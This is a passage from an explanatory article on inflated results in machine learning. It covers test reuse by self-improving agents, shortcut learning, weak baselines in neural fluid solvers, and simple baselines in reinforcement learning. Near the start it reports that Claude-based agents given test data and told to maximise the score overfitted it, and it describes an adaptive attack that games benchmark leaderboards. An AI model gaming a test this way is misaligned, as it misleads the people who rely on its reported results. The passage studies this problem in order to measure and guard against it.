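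*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of inflated results when a self-improving agent tests changes to itself. The agent picks the best of several candidates in each round, it tests for so many rounds that some worthless change eventually passes, and it designs later candidates in response to earlier scores on the same test. Standard corrections for multiple testing handle the first two by counting the tests. They don't handle the third, because they assume that the candidates were designed without using the test data.

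REUSE, the safeguard that Sun and colleagues propose, reports to the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any, and never a score. The agent's later ideas can therefore depend on the test only through the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite. If each round has K candidates and the system has accepted p changes in the t − 1 rounds so far, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible lists, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE divides one error allowance, say 5%, among all the comparisons that could occur under these lists. If the test data played no part in development, there is a 95% probability that all the accepted changes are real improvements.

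The drawback is that later improvements have to be larger to be detected reliably. With 2,000 test questions, eight candidates per round, and a candidate that differs from the current system on 10% of the questions, the paper's formula implies that REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 2.7 points in the first round. In round 100, after three accepted changes, the gain has to be about 6 points.

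Sun and colleagues tried this on one dataset, using a small language model to adjust a program that classifies forest cover. They ran 30 searches of 200 rounds for each method and called an accepted change false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 test examples, the simple rule of always keeping the best scorer accepted 75 false changes, about 19% of all the changes it accepted. The worst method's rate was 20.7%, and REUSE accepted no false changes. Yet the final programs were about equally good, improving on the starting program by 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. The false changes mainly distorted the record of progress. The reused test overstated the final gain by 0.43 points for the simple rule and 0.05 for REUSE.

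Other experiments also found little overfitting in the final result. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's model Claude improve models on eight datasets. A fresh agent then received a summary of that work, at most 32 tokens (word fragments) long, but had no access to the test data or the first agent's code. It largely matched the original performance. Such a short summary has little room for quirks of particular test examples, so most of the gains must have come from choices that work generally. But the result depended on the instructions. When the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the test score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

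Detailed feedback may weaken this protection. Public benchmarks may show little overfitting because researchers respond mainly to clear new records, which few submissions set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a benchmark with many tasks allows many possible rankings, so far more submissions can come first in one of them and reveal information about the test. They proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test size must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which is much faster.

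Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then used the feedback to choose which programs to combine. The final program ranked first on the test but not on held-out questions in 95% of trials when the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. The figure was 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. Developers don't normally submit thousands of random programs, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary work causes the same problem.

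## What is shortcut learning, and why does an ordinary test set miss it?

A team that tunes its baseline fairly and reports every run can still misread its score, because very different rules can produce the same right answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a model might learn by the data on which they work. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also work on new data from the same source. Fewer still, including the intended rule, keep working when something irrelevant to the task changes, such as the background of a picture. A shortcut is a rule that passes a test on data from the same source but fails when conditions change.

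Their illustration is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The test pictures had the same layout, so any of these rules would have worked on them. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

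A test set held back at random from the data catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But it contains the same accidental patterns as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. A bigger test set from the same source would measure that score more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

### Why training finds the easier rule

If two rules reduce a network's errors on the training examples equally well, nothing in the data favours the one the researchers intended. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the network learns the easier rule, and that which rule is easier depends on the network's design, the data, the measure of error and the optimizer.

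The star-and-moon network had a separate connection for every pixel, so it could use position directly, whereas the same shape produced a different pattern of pixels at each position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The usual measure of error also encourages shortcuts, because once an easy cue gets most examples right, little error remains to push the network towards a harder rule. Common optimizers also tend to find simple functions first.

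### A cue that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a task has two equally common answers, and a background cue agrees with the right one in 90% of training and test cases. A model that uses only the cue scores 90%. Another model ignores the cue and has real skill, answering correctly 80% of the time whatever the background, so it looks 10 points worse on the ordinary test.

| How often the cue agrees with the answer | Cue-only model | Skilled model |
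|---|---|---|
| 90% (the ordinary test) | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% (cue and answer unrelated) | 50% | 80% |
| 10% (cue usually misleads) | 10% | 80% |

If the cue's errors and the skill's errors are independent, a model that has both can be no more accurate than one that has only the cue. The cue is right and the skill wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The cue is therefore more likely to be right when they disagree, so the most accurate policy is to follow it every time, which again gives 90%. The skill can still help a model judge how confident to be, and training usually rewards that, but it adds nothing to accuracy until it is right more than 90% of the time.

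The ordinary test does contain the evidence against the cue-only model. The cue misleads in 200 of the 2,000 test cases. The cue-only model gets all 200 wrong, while the skilled model gets about 160 right. The average doesn't show this difference, and before anyone can examine those 200 cases separately, someone has to suspect the cue and record where it appears.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

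The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021, so the models are old. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied pneumonia detection with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

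A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because many of the pairs to be ranked consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. A predictor that used only the hospital, not the image, scored 0.861. A network could easily have used this information, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the source.

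The pneumonia network scored 0.815 in Indiana. That figure is uncertain because the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and hospitals differ in many ways besides how common the disease is. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training systems, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems.

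| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better cue, the ordinary test score rose and the outside score fell. In the most unequal sample, knowing only the hospital would give an AUC of about 0.76, which is higher than the network trained on the balanced sample achieved from the images.

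Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built training sets in which all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so an image's label could be determined from its source alone. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their model lost half its predictive performance on images from a region of Spain.

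They then edited images to find out what the model was using. X-rays carry a small marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of images, moving the marker from the positive image to the negative one multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Performance on outside data fell similarly with simpler models, and with a second training set whose positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new architectures had little effect, while better data had a large effect.

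Even testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could pass the outside test partly by recognising men.

### Language models that matched words

In language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer visited the doctors" does not follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer", although the words are the same. MNLI, a standard benchmark, contains few such pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched its training data for pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261. A model that answers "it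 follows" whenever the second sentence adds no new words would therefore be right on 89% of them.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which all the pairs overlap in this way and the rule is wrong half the time. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it scored at least 95% where the rule is right, but only 4% to 16% where the rule is wrong, depending on the type of sentence. Guessing would have given 50%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, because crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI but scored 75% where the rule is right and 77% where it is wrong.

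When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS and no worse on MNLI. BERT could therefore learn the harder rule, but the original data had too few examples that required it. The improvement depended partly on which examples were added. When the extra training left out certain types of sentence, BERT sometimes got all the sentences of a missing type wrong. The original failure is also easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes an automatic way to find such cues, reports that a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the misleading word-overlap cases.

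### Has scale reduced the problem?

Larger language models seem to rely less on word overlap. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, the largest with 405 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers). The larger models did better on HANS when the prompt included a few worked examples, and the paper found almost no HANS items in the training data it checked. A model that always follows the overlap rule gets about 50% on HANS, so a model that scores much higher can't always be following the rule.

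Other cues in the same kind of task have lasted longer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted words from inference questions and found that eight language models still exploited cues typical of MNLI, even in newly written items the models could not have seen. Model size made little difference to how much they exploited these cues.

The largest comparison of image models, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), had a similar result. It tested 194 models that match pictures with captions. One test used composite pictures of city and country cars, with a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, that could each suggest the wrong answer. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst. The rank correlation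 between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet but 0.05 on this test. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the car test.

Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the cars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. None of the 194 models is a chat model, and all are small by current standards, with at most 3.6 billion parameters.

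In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions about pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and narrowed them down to 124. Each had a different misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day in a question about the weather. The best of 15 chat models that accept images got 37.9% right, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. This gap exaggerates the problem, because the questions were chosen from those a strong model had answered wrongly, and models often fail on the same questions.

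The researchers also generated 1,240 new pictures with the same cues. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored highest on these, at 51.5%. Selection still affects the scores, because the researchers kept only cues that had lowered accuracy by 30 points for at least one of three models. But it doesn't obviously favour small models over large ones, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.1% on these pictures, below the 42.6% of its 11-billion-parameter version.

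More recent models still make errors of this kind. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) classified the mistakes of 28 models on scientific problems with images. For the median model, 21.5% of the classified errors occurred because a pattern common in training data overrode what the image showed. Because this is a share of errors, it can stay high even as models make fewer mistakes overall. These studies suggest that scale has helped with particular cues, but that size alone doesn't reliably make a model ignore misleading ones. There is stronger evidence that better training data helps.

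### When is a cue useful knowledge?

A cue that still holds where people use the model is arguably knowledge that the model should use. Umbrellas, for example, usually do mean rain. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on pictures with misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not seen before rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. In the invented example, the cue-only model is the better choice wherever the cue agrees with the answer more than 80% of the time.

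Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The objection is right when the claim is only about prediction and the cue will last. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8% of those from the emergency department. If the hospital keeps the same scanners and departments, a model that recognises the department will better estimate how many of next month's X-rays will show pneumonia.

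The same model is less useful as a second opinion on a patient, because the radiologist already knows which department the patient came from. If she treats the model's output as independent evidence about the lungs, she counts that information twice.

A cue can also hold at every hospital and still be useless, as with the chest drains that models used to identify collapsed lungs. Tests at outside hospitals would confirm that the cue works, but it can't help with the patients who still need a diagnosis. To be useful, a cue must hold for the cases in which somebody will rely on the answer.

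Training a model to ignore a cue can make it more accurate in new places. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia model to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It made better predictions at outside hospitals than a model with standard training.

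Even when a cue is usually right, relying on it concentrates a model's errors in the cases where the cue misleads. These are the 10% of cases that the cue-only model gets wrong. In one of the tests that Sarridis and colleagues used, the model must decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and blond men are rare in the dataset. A model that uses sex as a cue to hair colour can have a high average score and still misclassify most of the blond men.

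## What did the fullest audit of one field find?

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is the most detailed check for weak baselines and selective reporting in a single field. It reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compare its speed with that of ordinary simulation methods. The field suits such a check because the ordinary methods are decades old, well documented and often quick to run, so an outsider can measure how well a paper's baseline should have done.

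### Speed and accuracy in fluid simulation

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. The Navier–Stokes equations do this for the velocity and pressure of a fluid, such as the air around a car. Mathematicians can rarely solve them exactly, so engineers use a numerical solver, a program that divides space into a grid of cells and computes the flow in each cell, one small time step after another.

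Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take longer. In two dimensions, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells. Many solvers must then halve the time step as well to remain stable, so the work grows about eightfold. A user who can accept a rougher answer can use a grid of 64 by 64 cells instead of 256 by 256 and do about a sixty-fourth of the work.

To build a neural solver, researchers run a numerical solver many times with different starting conditions and train a network to predict the results. The network is fast because it can jump over many time steps at once, but its answers are usually less accurate than the ones it learned from. An engineer comparing thousands of slightly different car bodies might accept lower accuracy in exchange for speed.

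Timing the network against the fine-grid runs that produced its training data is unfair, because it compares a rough answer with a precise one when the numerical solver could also have produced a rough answer quickly. McGreivy and Hakim point out that such a comparison could make a method seem orders of magnitude faster than itself. Their first rule of fair comparison is that the two methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time. Their second rule is that the numerical method must be efficient for the equation in question. The second rule is hard to follow because even specialists with years of experience struggle to predict which method will be fastest on a given problem.

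### Sixty papers out of 76

The search began with a list of researchers known to work on the subject and spread through their publications, co-authors and citations. It produced 358 candidates, of which 82 met the criteria. To qualify, a paper had to be available by 1 April 2023, use machine learning to solve a fluid-related PDE, and compare the speed of its method, or a stand-in such as the number of grid cells, with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

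McGreivy and Hakim took the main comparison from each of the 76 winning papers, from the abstract where possible, and checked it against their two rules. Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule and so used a weak baseline, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. The notes on individual papers show that 41 broke the first rule, on equal accuracy, and 25 broke the second, including six that broke both.

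The papers that failed the audit claimed speed-ups of up to a millionfold, while the largest speed-up offered as a main result in the 14 papers that passed was about fivefold. Nine of the ten most cited papers failed.

The grading involved judgement, and nobody outside the project repeated it. McGreivy judged the papers against both rules, and Hakim also judged them against the second. They emailed the researchers behind every paper and received 15 replies about 23 papers. In seven replies the researchers agreed and suggested improvements, in two they supplied further information, and in six they disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their 76 entries as a result. When they were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they counted it as having done so.

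Three papers failed the second rule because their abstracts quoted a win over a weaker baseline, even though the papers also reported results for a stronger one. This was strict, and two of the three had no other fault. Counting those two as passes would lower the failure rate to 58 out of 76, or 76%.

The audit's scope limits its result more than its grading does. McGreivy and Hakim left out weather and climate models, solid materials, quantum mechanics, common approximate models of turbulence, and inverse problems, in which researchers work backwards from measurements to unknown causes. Their 79% figure doesn't apply to any of these.

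### Ten results with a stronger baseline

McGreivy and Hakim also used a better numerical method or a coarser grid to repeat the comparisons in ten papers. Several of these papers used Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow, or the Poisson equation, which many fluid simulations solve at every time step to find the pressure.

| Neural method and problem | Published result | Against the stronger baseline |
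|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, 2D flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Physics-informed neural operator, 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Learned grid formulas, Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer |
| Learned correction to a coarse solver, 2D flow | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| DeepONet, 1D transport by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
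| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned correction to a coarse solver, Burgers' equation | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Neural Green's function, Poisson equation | up to 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |
| Learned iterative solver, Poisson equation | 2–3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Message-passing solver, Burgers' and wave equations | faster | 1,000 times slower |

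The stronger baseline beat the neural method in seven of the ten cases. The earlier bookkeeping for a reported gain applies here too, except that speed-ups multiply instead of adding:

reported speed-up = (speed of strong baseline / speed of weak baseline) × true speed-up.

For DeepONet, the original numerical solver took 0.009 seconds and the replacement solver took 0.00006 seconds at similar accuracy, making the replacement 150 times as fast. The published speed-up was only 24, so the network is about six times slower than the replacement solver, which McGreivy and Hakim round to ten. For the Fourier neural operator, a weak baseline accounts for a factor of about 140 in the published speed-up, and the network accounts for the remaining factor of 7. Even that 7 depends partly on hardware, because the network ran on a graphics processor and the replacement solver ran on a laptop's ordinary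 processor.

The learned iterative solver shows how a well-regarded method can still be a weak baseline. Its developers followed the first rule and compared it with a multigrid method, which specialists generally prefer for large Poisson problems. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, the multigrid method took almost 20 seconds. But the problem was small enough to solve with LU decomposition, a standard direct method for linear equations, which took 0.012 seconds.

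These ten papers are not a random sample, so seven losses in ten can't serve as an estimate for the whole field. McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where efficient specialised methods exist and can run on a laptop. Neural methods might do better on problems with complicated shapes. One of the audit's findings, on the 80-fold result, has independent confirmation. The team that had published that result later tested a similar method against a stronger baseline and saw "little potential for accelerating 2D turbulence beyond traditional spectral solvers".

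### What papers leave out

Weak baselines can make a worse method appear to beat a better one. McGreivy and Hakim also asked what happens to methods that their developers know are slow, and found a group of papers that could help answer this.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to satisfy an equation, so that the network itself represents the solution. Researchers usually have to repeat this training for every new problem. It takes hours to days for most partial differential equations, while a numerical solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 papers in which researchers used PINNs to solve fluid-related equations and measured their accuracy against a numerical solver's output. Those researchers had used both methods, so they must have noticed which was slower.

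Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 61 (80%) compared speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Five of the 60 PINN papers (8%) did so, and only seven mentioned the comparison anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this a natural experiment and conclude that researchers usually highlight a favourable comparison and rarely report an unfavourable one.

The contrast between 80% and 8% is weaker evidence than it looks. The first group included only papers that compared speed, while the PINN group also included papers that didn't. Of the seven PINN papers that did compare speed, five reported the comparison in the abstract, which is 71% and close to the other group's 80%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how many papers compared speed at all, and that rate is unknown for fast methods because the review excluded papers that compared only accuracy. PINN researchers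 may also have thought that a well-known weakness needed no mention. The more useful finding is that 53 of the 60 PINN papers left out a serious drawback that readers would need to know about.

The review also contains more direct evidence. One paper reported that a plasma simulation needed 25% fewer steps with machine learning, but its first author told McGreivy and Hakim privately that the running time was significantly longer. Another paper said in its abstract that its method often outperformed the finite element method, a standard numerical technique, but its appendix showed that a more accurate version of that technique did better. Other papers gave running times for some equations but not others.

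McGreivy and Hakim also read the abstracts of papers citing one influential article on machine learning for fluids. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. Researchers naturally highlight their successes in abstracts, and papers that cite a celebrated success may be more positive than most. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but no proof.

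McGreivy's own experience shows how failures go unreported. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), he recalls trying a PINN as a doctoral student at Princeton. It worked poorly when he replaced an equation from the original paper with another very simple one, and no amount of tuning helped on slightly harder equations. He never published a paper about this, only a poster at an obscure conference. A friend at another university had failed in the same way, but neither had known about the other's attempt.

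### How many runs repay the training?

A neural solver that is faster at equal accuracy may still cost more overall, because somebody has to generate the training data and train the network first. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that papers report how many runs it takes to recover this cost. If one run of the standard solver takes time t and the neural solver is s times faster, the break-even number of runs is

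N = (data cost + training cost) / (t × (1 − 1/s)).

The denominator is the time saved on each run. Suppose data and training take 100 hours, a standard run takes one hour, and the network is seven times faster (s = 7). Each run then saves 6/7 of an hour, so it takes about 117 runs to make up the initial 100 hours. If s is 1 or less, no number of runs is enough, because the network is no faster than the standard method.

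A weak baseline distorts this figure badly. Suppose a paper reports the same 100 hours of preparation, a one-hour standard run and a 1,000-fold speed-up. The network appears to make up for its preparation time after 101 runs. But if an efficient solver takes only seven times as long as the network, it finishes in about 25 seconds. Each use of the network then saves less than 22 seconds, and recovering the 100 hours takes nearly 17,000 runs.

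### Would harder problems favour neural solvers?

Lorena Barba, a computational scientist at George Washington University, had already warned about questionable baselines in a 2023 talk, *Anti Patterns of Scientific Machine Learning to Fool the Masses*. According to McGreivy, she called the audit "solid evidence" for concerns about hype. Stephan Hoyer's team at Google Research had independently reached similar conclusions. Hoyer said the audit summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate, which he found more promising.

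Johannes Brandstetter, who had helped develop the message-passing solver in the table, was more hopeful, arguing that machine learning might do better on complex industrial problems. He has a commercial interest in this because he co-founded a company that sells AI-based physics simulations. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), he accepted that the audit had revealed problems with fair comparison and called for stronger benchmark problems.

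In *Breakeven complexity* (2026), Zhang, Marwah and colleagues tested whether harder problems favour neural solvers. They matched each of eight neural solvers with a coarser numerical run of equal error on the same type of graphics processor, then applied the break-even formula. On three simple two-dimensional problems, the neural solvers generally needed hundreds of thousands of runs to break even. Some never did, because the coarse numerical run was quicker than the network.

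More training didn't necessarily help a network save time overall. On the simple Navier–Stokes problem, one network needed about 32,000 runs to make up for 1,000 seconds of preparation and about 1.6 million to make up for 64,000 seconds. The extra training reduced its average error from 0.73% to 0.14%, but each use of the network could save very little time because a standard run took only 0.04 seconds, even on the fine grid.

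The networks did better on the fourth problem, flow past several obstacles. A standard run took 137 seconds on average, and the networks typically saved time overall after a few thousand runs. Coarser grids were also less useful here, since the error rose steeply even when they saved only a tenth of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks also compared better when a problem was made harder by adding dimensions, simulating a longer period or making the flow less steady. They conclude that neural solvers have better prospects than McGreivy and Hakim suggested.

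Their figures support some of that optimism, but the networks' errors also grew as the problems became harder. The calculation leaves out the computation used to search for good training settings and for any earlier general training of the network. It also depends on whether the numerical program was an efficient choice for flow past obstacles. If a faster program exists, the break-even number rises, as it did in the 25-second example.

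Neural solvers look even better when researchers leave preparation out of the comparison. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, left it out deliberately, to represent a network that engineers will use an almost unlimited number of times. On two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow, their network was about ten times faster than an efficient numerical solver at errors of around 1%, on both ordinary and graphics processors. This is close to the sevenfold advantage that remained after the audit. At high accuracy, however, the numerical solvers did better on all three problems in the study.

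On a problem about water seeping through rock, the reason was that the network's error levelled off. Eight times as much training data reduced it only from 0.92% to 0.49%. A third problem, the air pressure on a car's surface, is closer to the industrial uses that Brandstetter had in mind. The network's average error was 12% to 13.5%, and it ran faster than the numerical solver at comparable error. That solver was OpenFOAM, a widely used program that McGreivy and Hakim had described as an inefficient general-purpose tool, so a specialised solver might reduce the network's speed advantage.

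Some newer papers test their own methods more strictly. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsens the numerical solver's grid until its accuracy matches the network's. It reports that, under this test, its own method is modestly faster than the numerical solver but many existing neural solvers are slower. *DGNet* (2026) plots running time against error for a numerical solver on the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which describe nerve impulses, and reports that its own method reaches similar accuracy in a fraction of the time. It compares against only one numerical method, so it doesn't check whether the second rule is met.

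Shared benchmarks introduced since 2022 show that the performance of neural solvers depends strongly on the type of problem, according to *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026). The review treats the 79% figure as the most direct evidence of a credibility problem in the field. It recommends that researchers report how a solver performs on inputs unlike its training data, and that they count data generation and training as part of the computation it requires. A network that needs retraining whenever an engineer changes the type of car may never reach its break-even number.

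## How much of deep reinforcement learning's reported progress survives better baselines and more runs?

In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. When the field took off in the mid-2010s, it had no outside standard like the numerical solvers that specialists in fluid dynamics have improved for decades. Researchers mostly compared each new method with slightly older deep RL methods on simulated robots and Atari video games. From 2017 onwards, several groups tried far simpler methods on the same tasks, retuned old methods, or repeated experiments many more times, and only some of the reported progress held up.

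### Simple policies for simulated robots

The best-known robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and belong to OpenAI's Gym collection. In each task a simple body has to move forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, and Swimmer wriggles through a liquid. A program reads the positions and speeds of the joints, sets a torque for each joint, and earns reward mainly for forward speed. The rule that turns readings into torques is called a policy, and in deep RL it is a neural network.

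Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, replaced the network with a linear policy, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant. They also tried a slightly richer policy that feeds random mixtures of the readings through sine functions and takes a weighted sum of the results. They trained both policies with an ordinary RL algorithm and compared them with published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO, then a popular deep RL algorithm.

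| Task | Linear policy | Sine policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The sine policy beat the network on five of the six tasks, and the linear policy never scored more than 14% below the network. For these comparisons, both simple policies ran without the random variation in actions used in training. With that variation, the sine policy beat the network on only three tasks.

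The widest gap, on Swimmer, probably reflects a weak baseline. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) describe how a simulated swimmer can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, almost exactly the network's score. A later study changed one setting for this task, the discount factor, which controls how much a program values later rewards. A neural network trained with PPO, a successor to TRPO, then scored 334.

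The experiment shows that a high score on these tasks didn't require a deep network. It isn't evidence against reinforcement learning, because the simple policies were trained with it too. They did well partly because the tasks were narrow. Each robot started in nearly the same position every time, and a walker that had learned to walk well fell over after a small push and couldn't get up. When Rajeswaran and colleagues sometimes started the walker on the ground, the largest sine policy did best, the neural network came second, and the linear policy learned a less efficient gait.

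### Random search

The learning algorithm turned out to be replaceable as well. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies with a method whose basic form is at least 50 years old. It starts with every weight at zero and draws a batch of random directions, each of which is a small change to all the weights at once. For each direction it runs the robot twice, once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and records the two rewards, r₊ and r₋. It then updates the weights:

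new weights = old weights + step size / (b × σ) × sum of (r₊ − r₋) × direction.

The sum covers only the b directions whose better run scored highest, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards from those runs. If adding a change scores 120 points and subtracting it scores 100, the weights move towards the change, but if both score 110, that direction has no effect on the weights. Dividing by σ stops the steps from growing as the rewards become more variable. The strongest version also rescales the sensor readings to a common range, and the method failed on Humanoid without this step.

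Mania and colleagues compared their scores with those of TRPO and of SAC, a newer deep RL algorithm, after the same number of simulated time steps.

| Task | Steps (millions) | Random search | SAC | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 3,306 | about 3,000 | about 1,250 |
| Walker | 5 | 4,205 | about 3,500 | about 800 |
| Ant | 10 | 2,072 | about 2,500 | about 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 5,024 | about 11,500 | about 1,800 |

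Random search beat TRPO on every task, and it beat SAC on some tasks and lost on others. On one machine with 48 processors, it typically took 21 minutes to train a Humanoid policy to a score of 6,000, while TRPO needed about a day.

This comparison has some of the faults it was meant to expose. Mania and colleagues read competing methods' scores off graphs in other papers, and they chose their own method's settings using the same three random seeds that produced the scores in the table. They then ran their method with 100 new seeds, a test few deep RL researchers had the compute to run. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker, one of the two tasks on which it had beaten SAC. They also asked whether the amount of data a method is reported to need should include tuning runs, which are usually left out.

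### Robots that ignore their own state

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, simplified the policy further by removing the sensor readings. Each joint follows a wave fixed in advance:

desired position = a × sin(θ + φ) + b.

The amplitude a, the offset b and the shift φ relative to the other joints are constants. θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it pushes. A general-purpose search program tunes about a dozen such numbers. A standard motor controller, which does read the joints, turns the desired positions into torques.

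| Task | Oscillators | Random search | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 25 | 240 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 444 | 563 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 265 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 11,267 | 10,538 |

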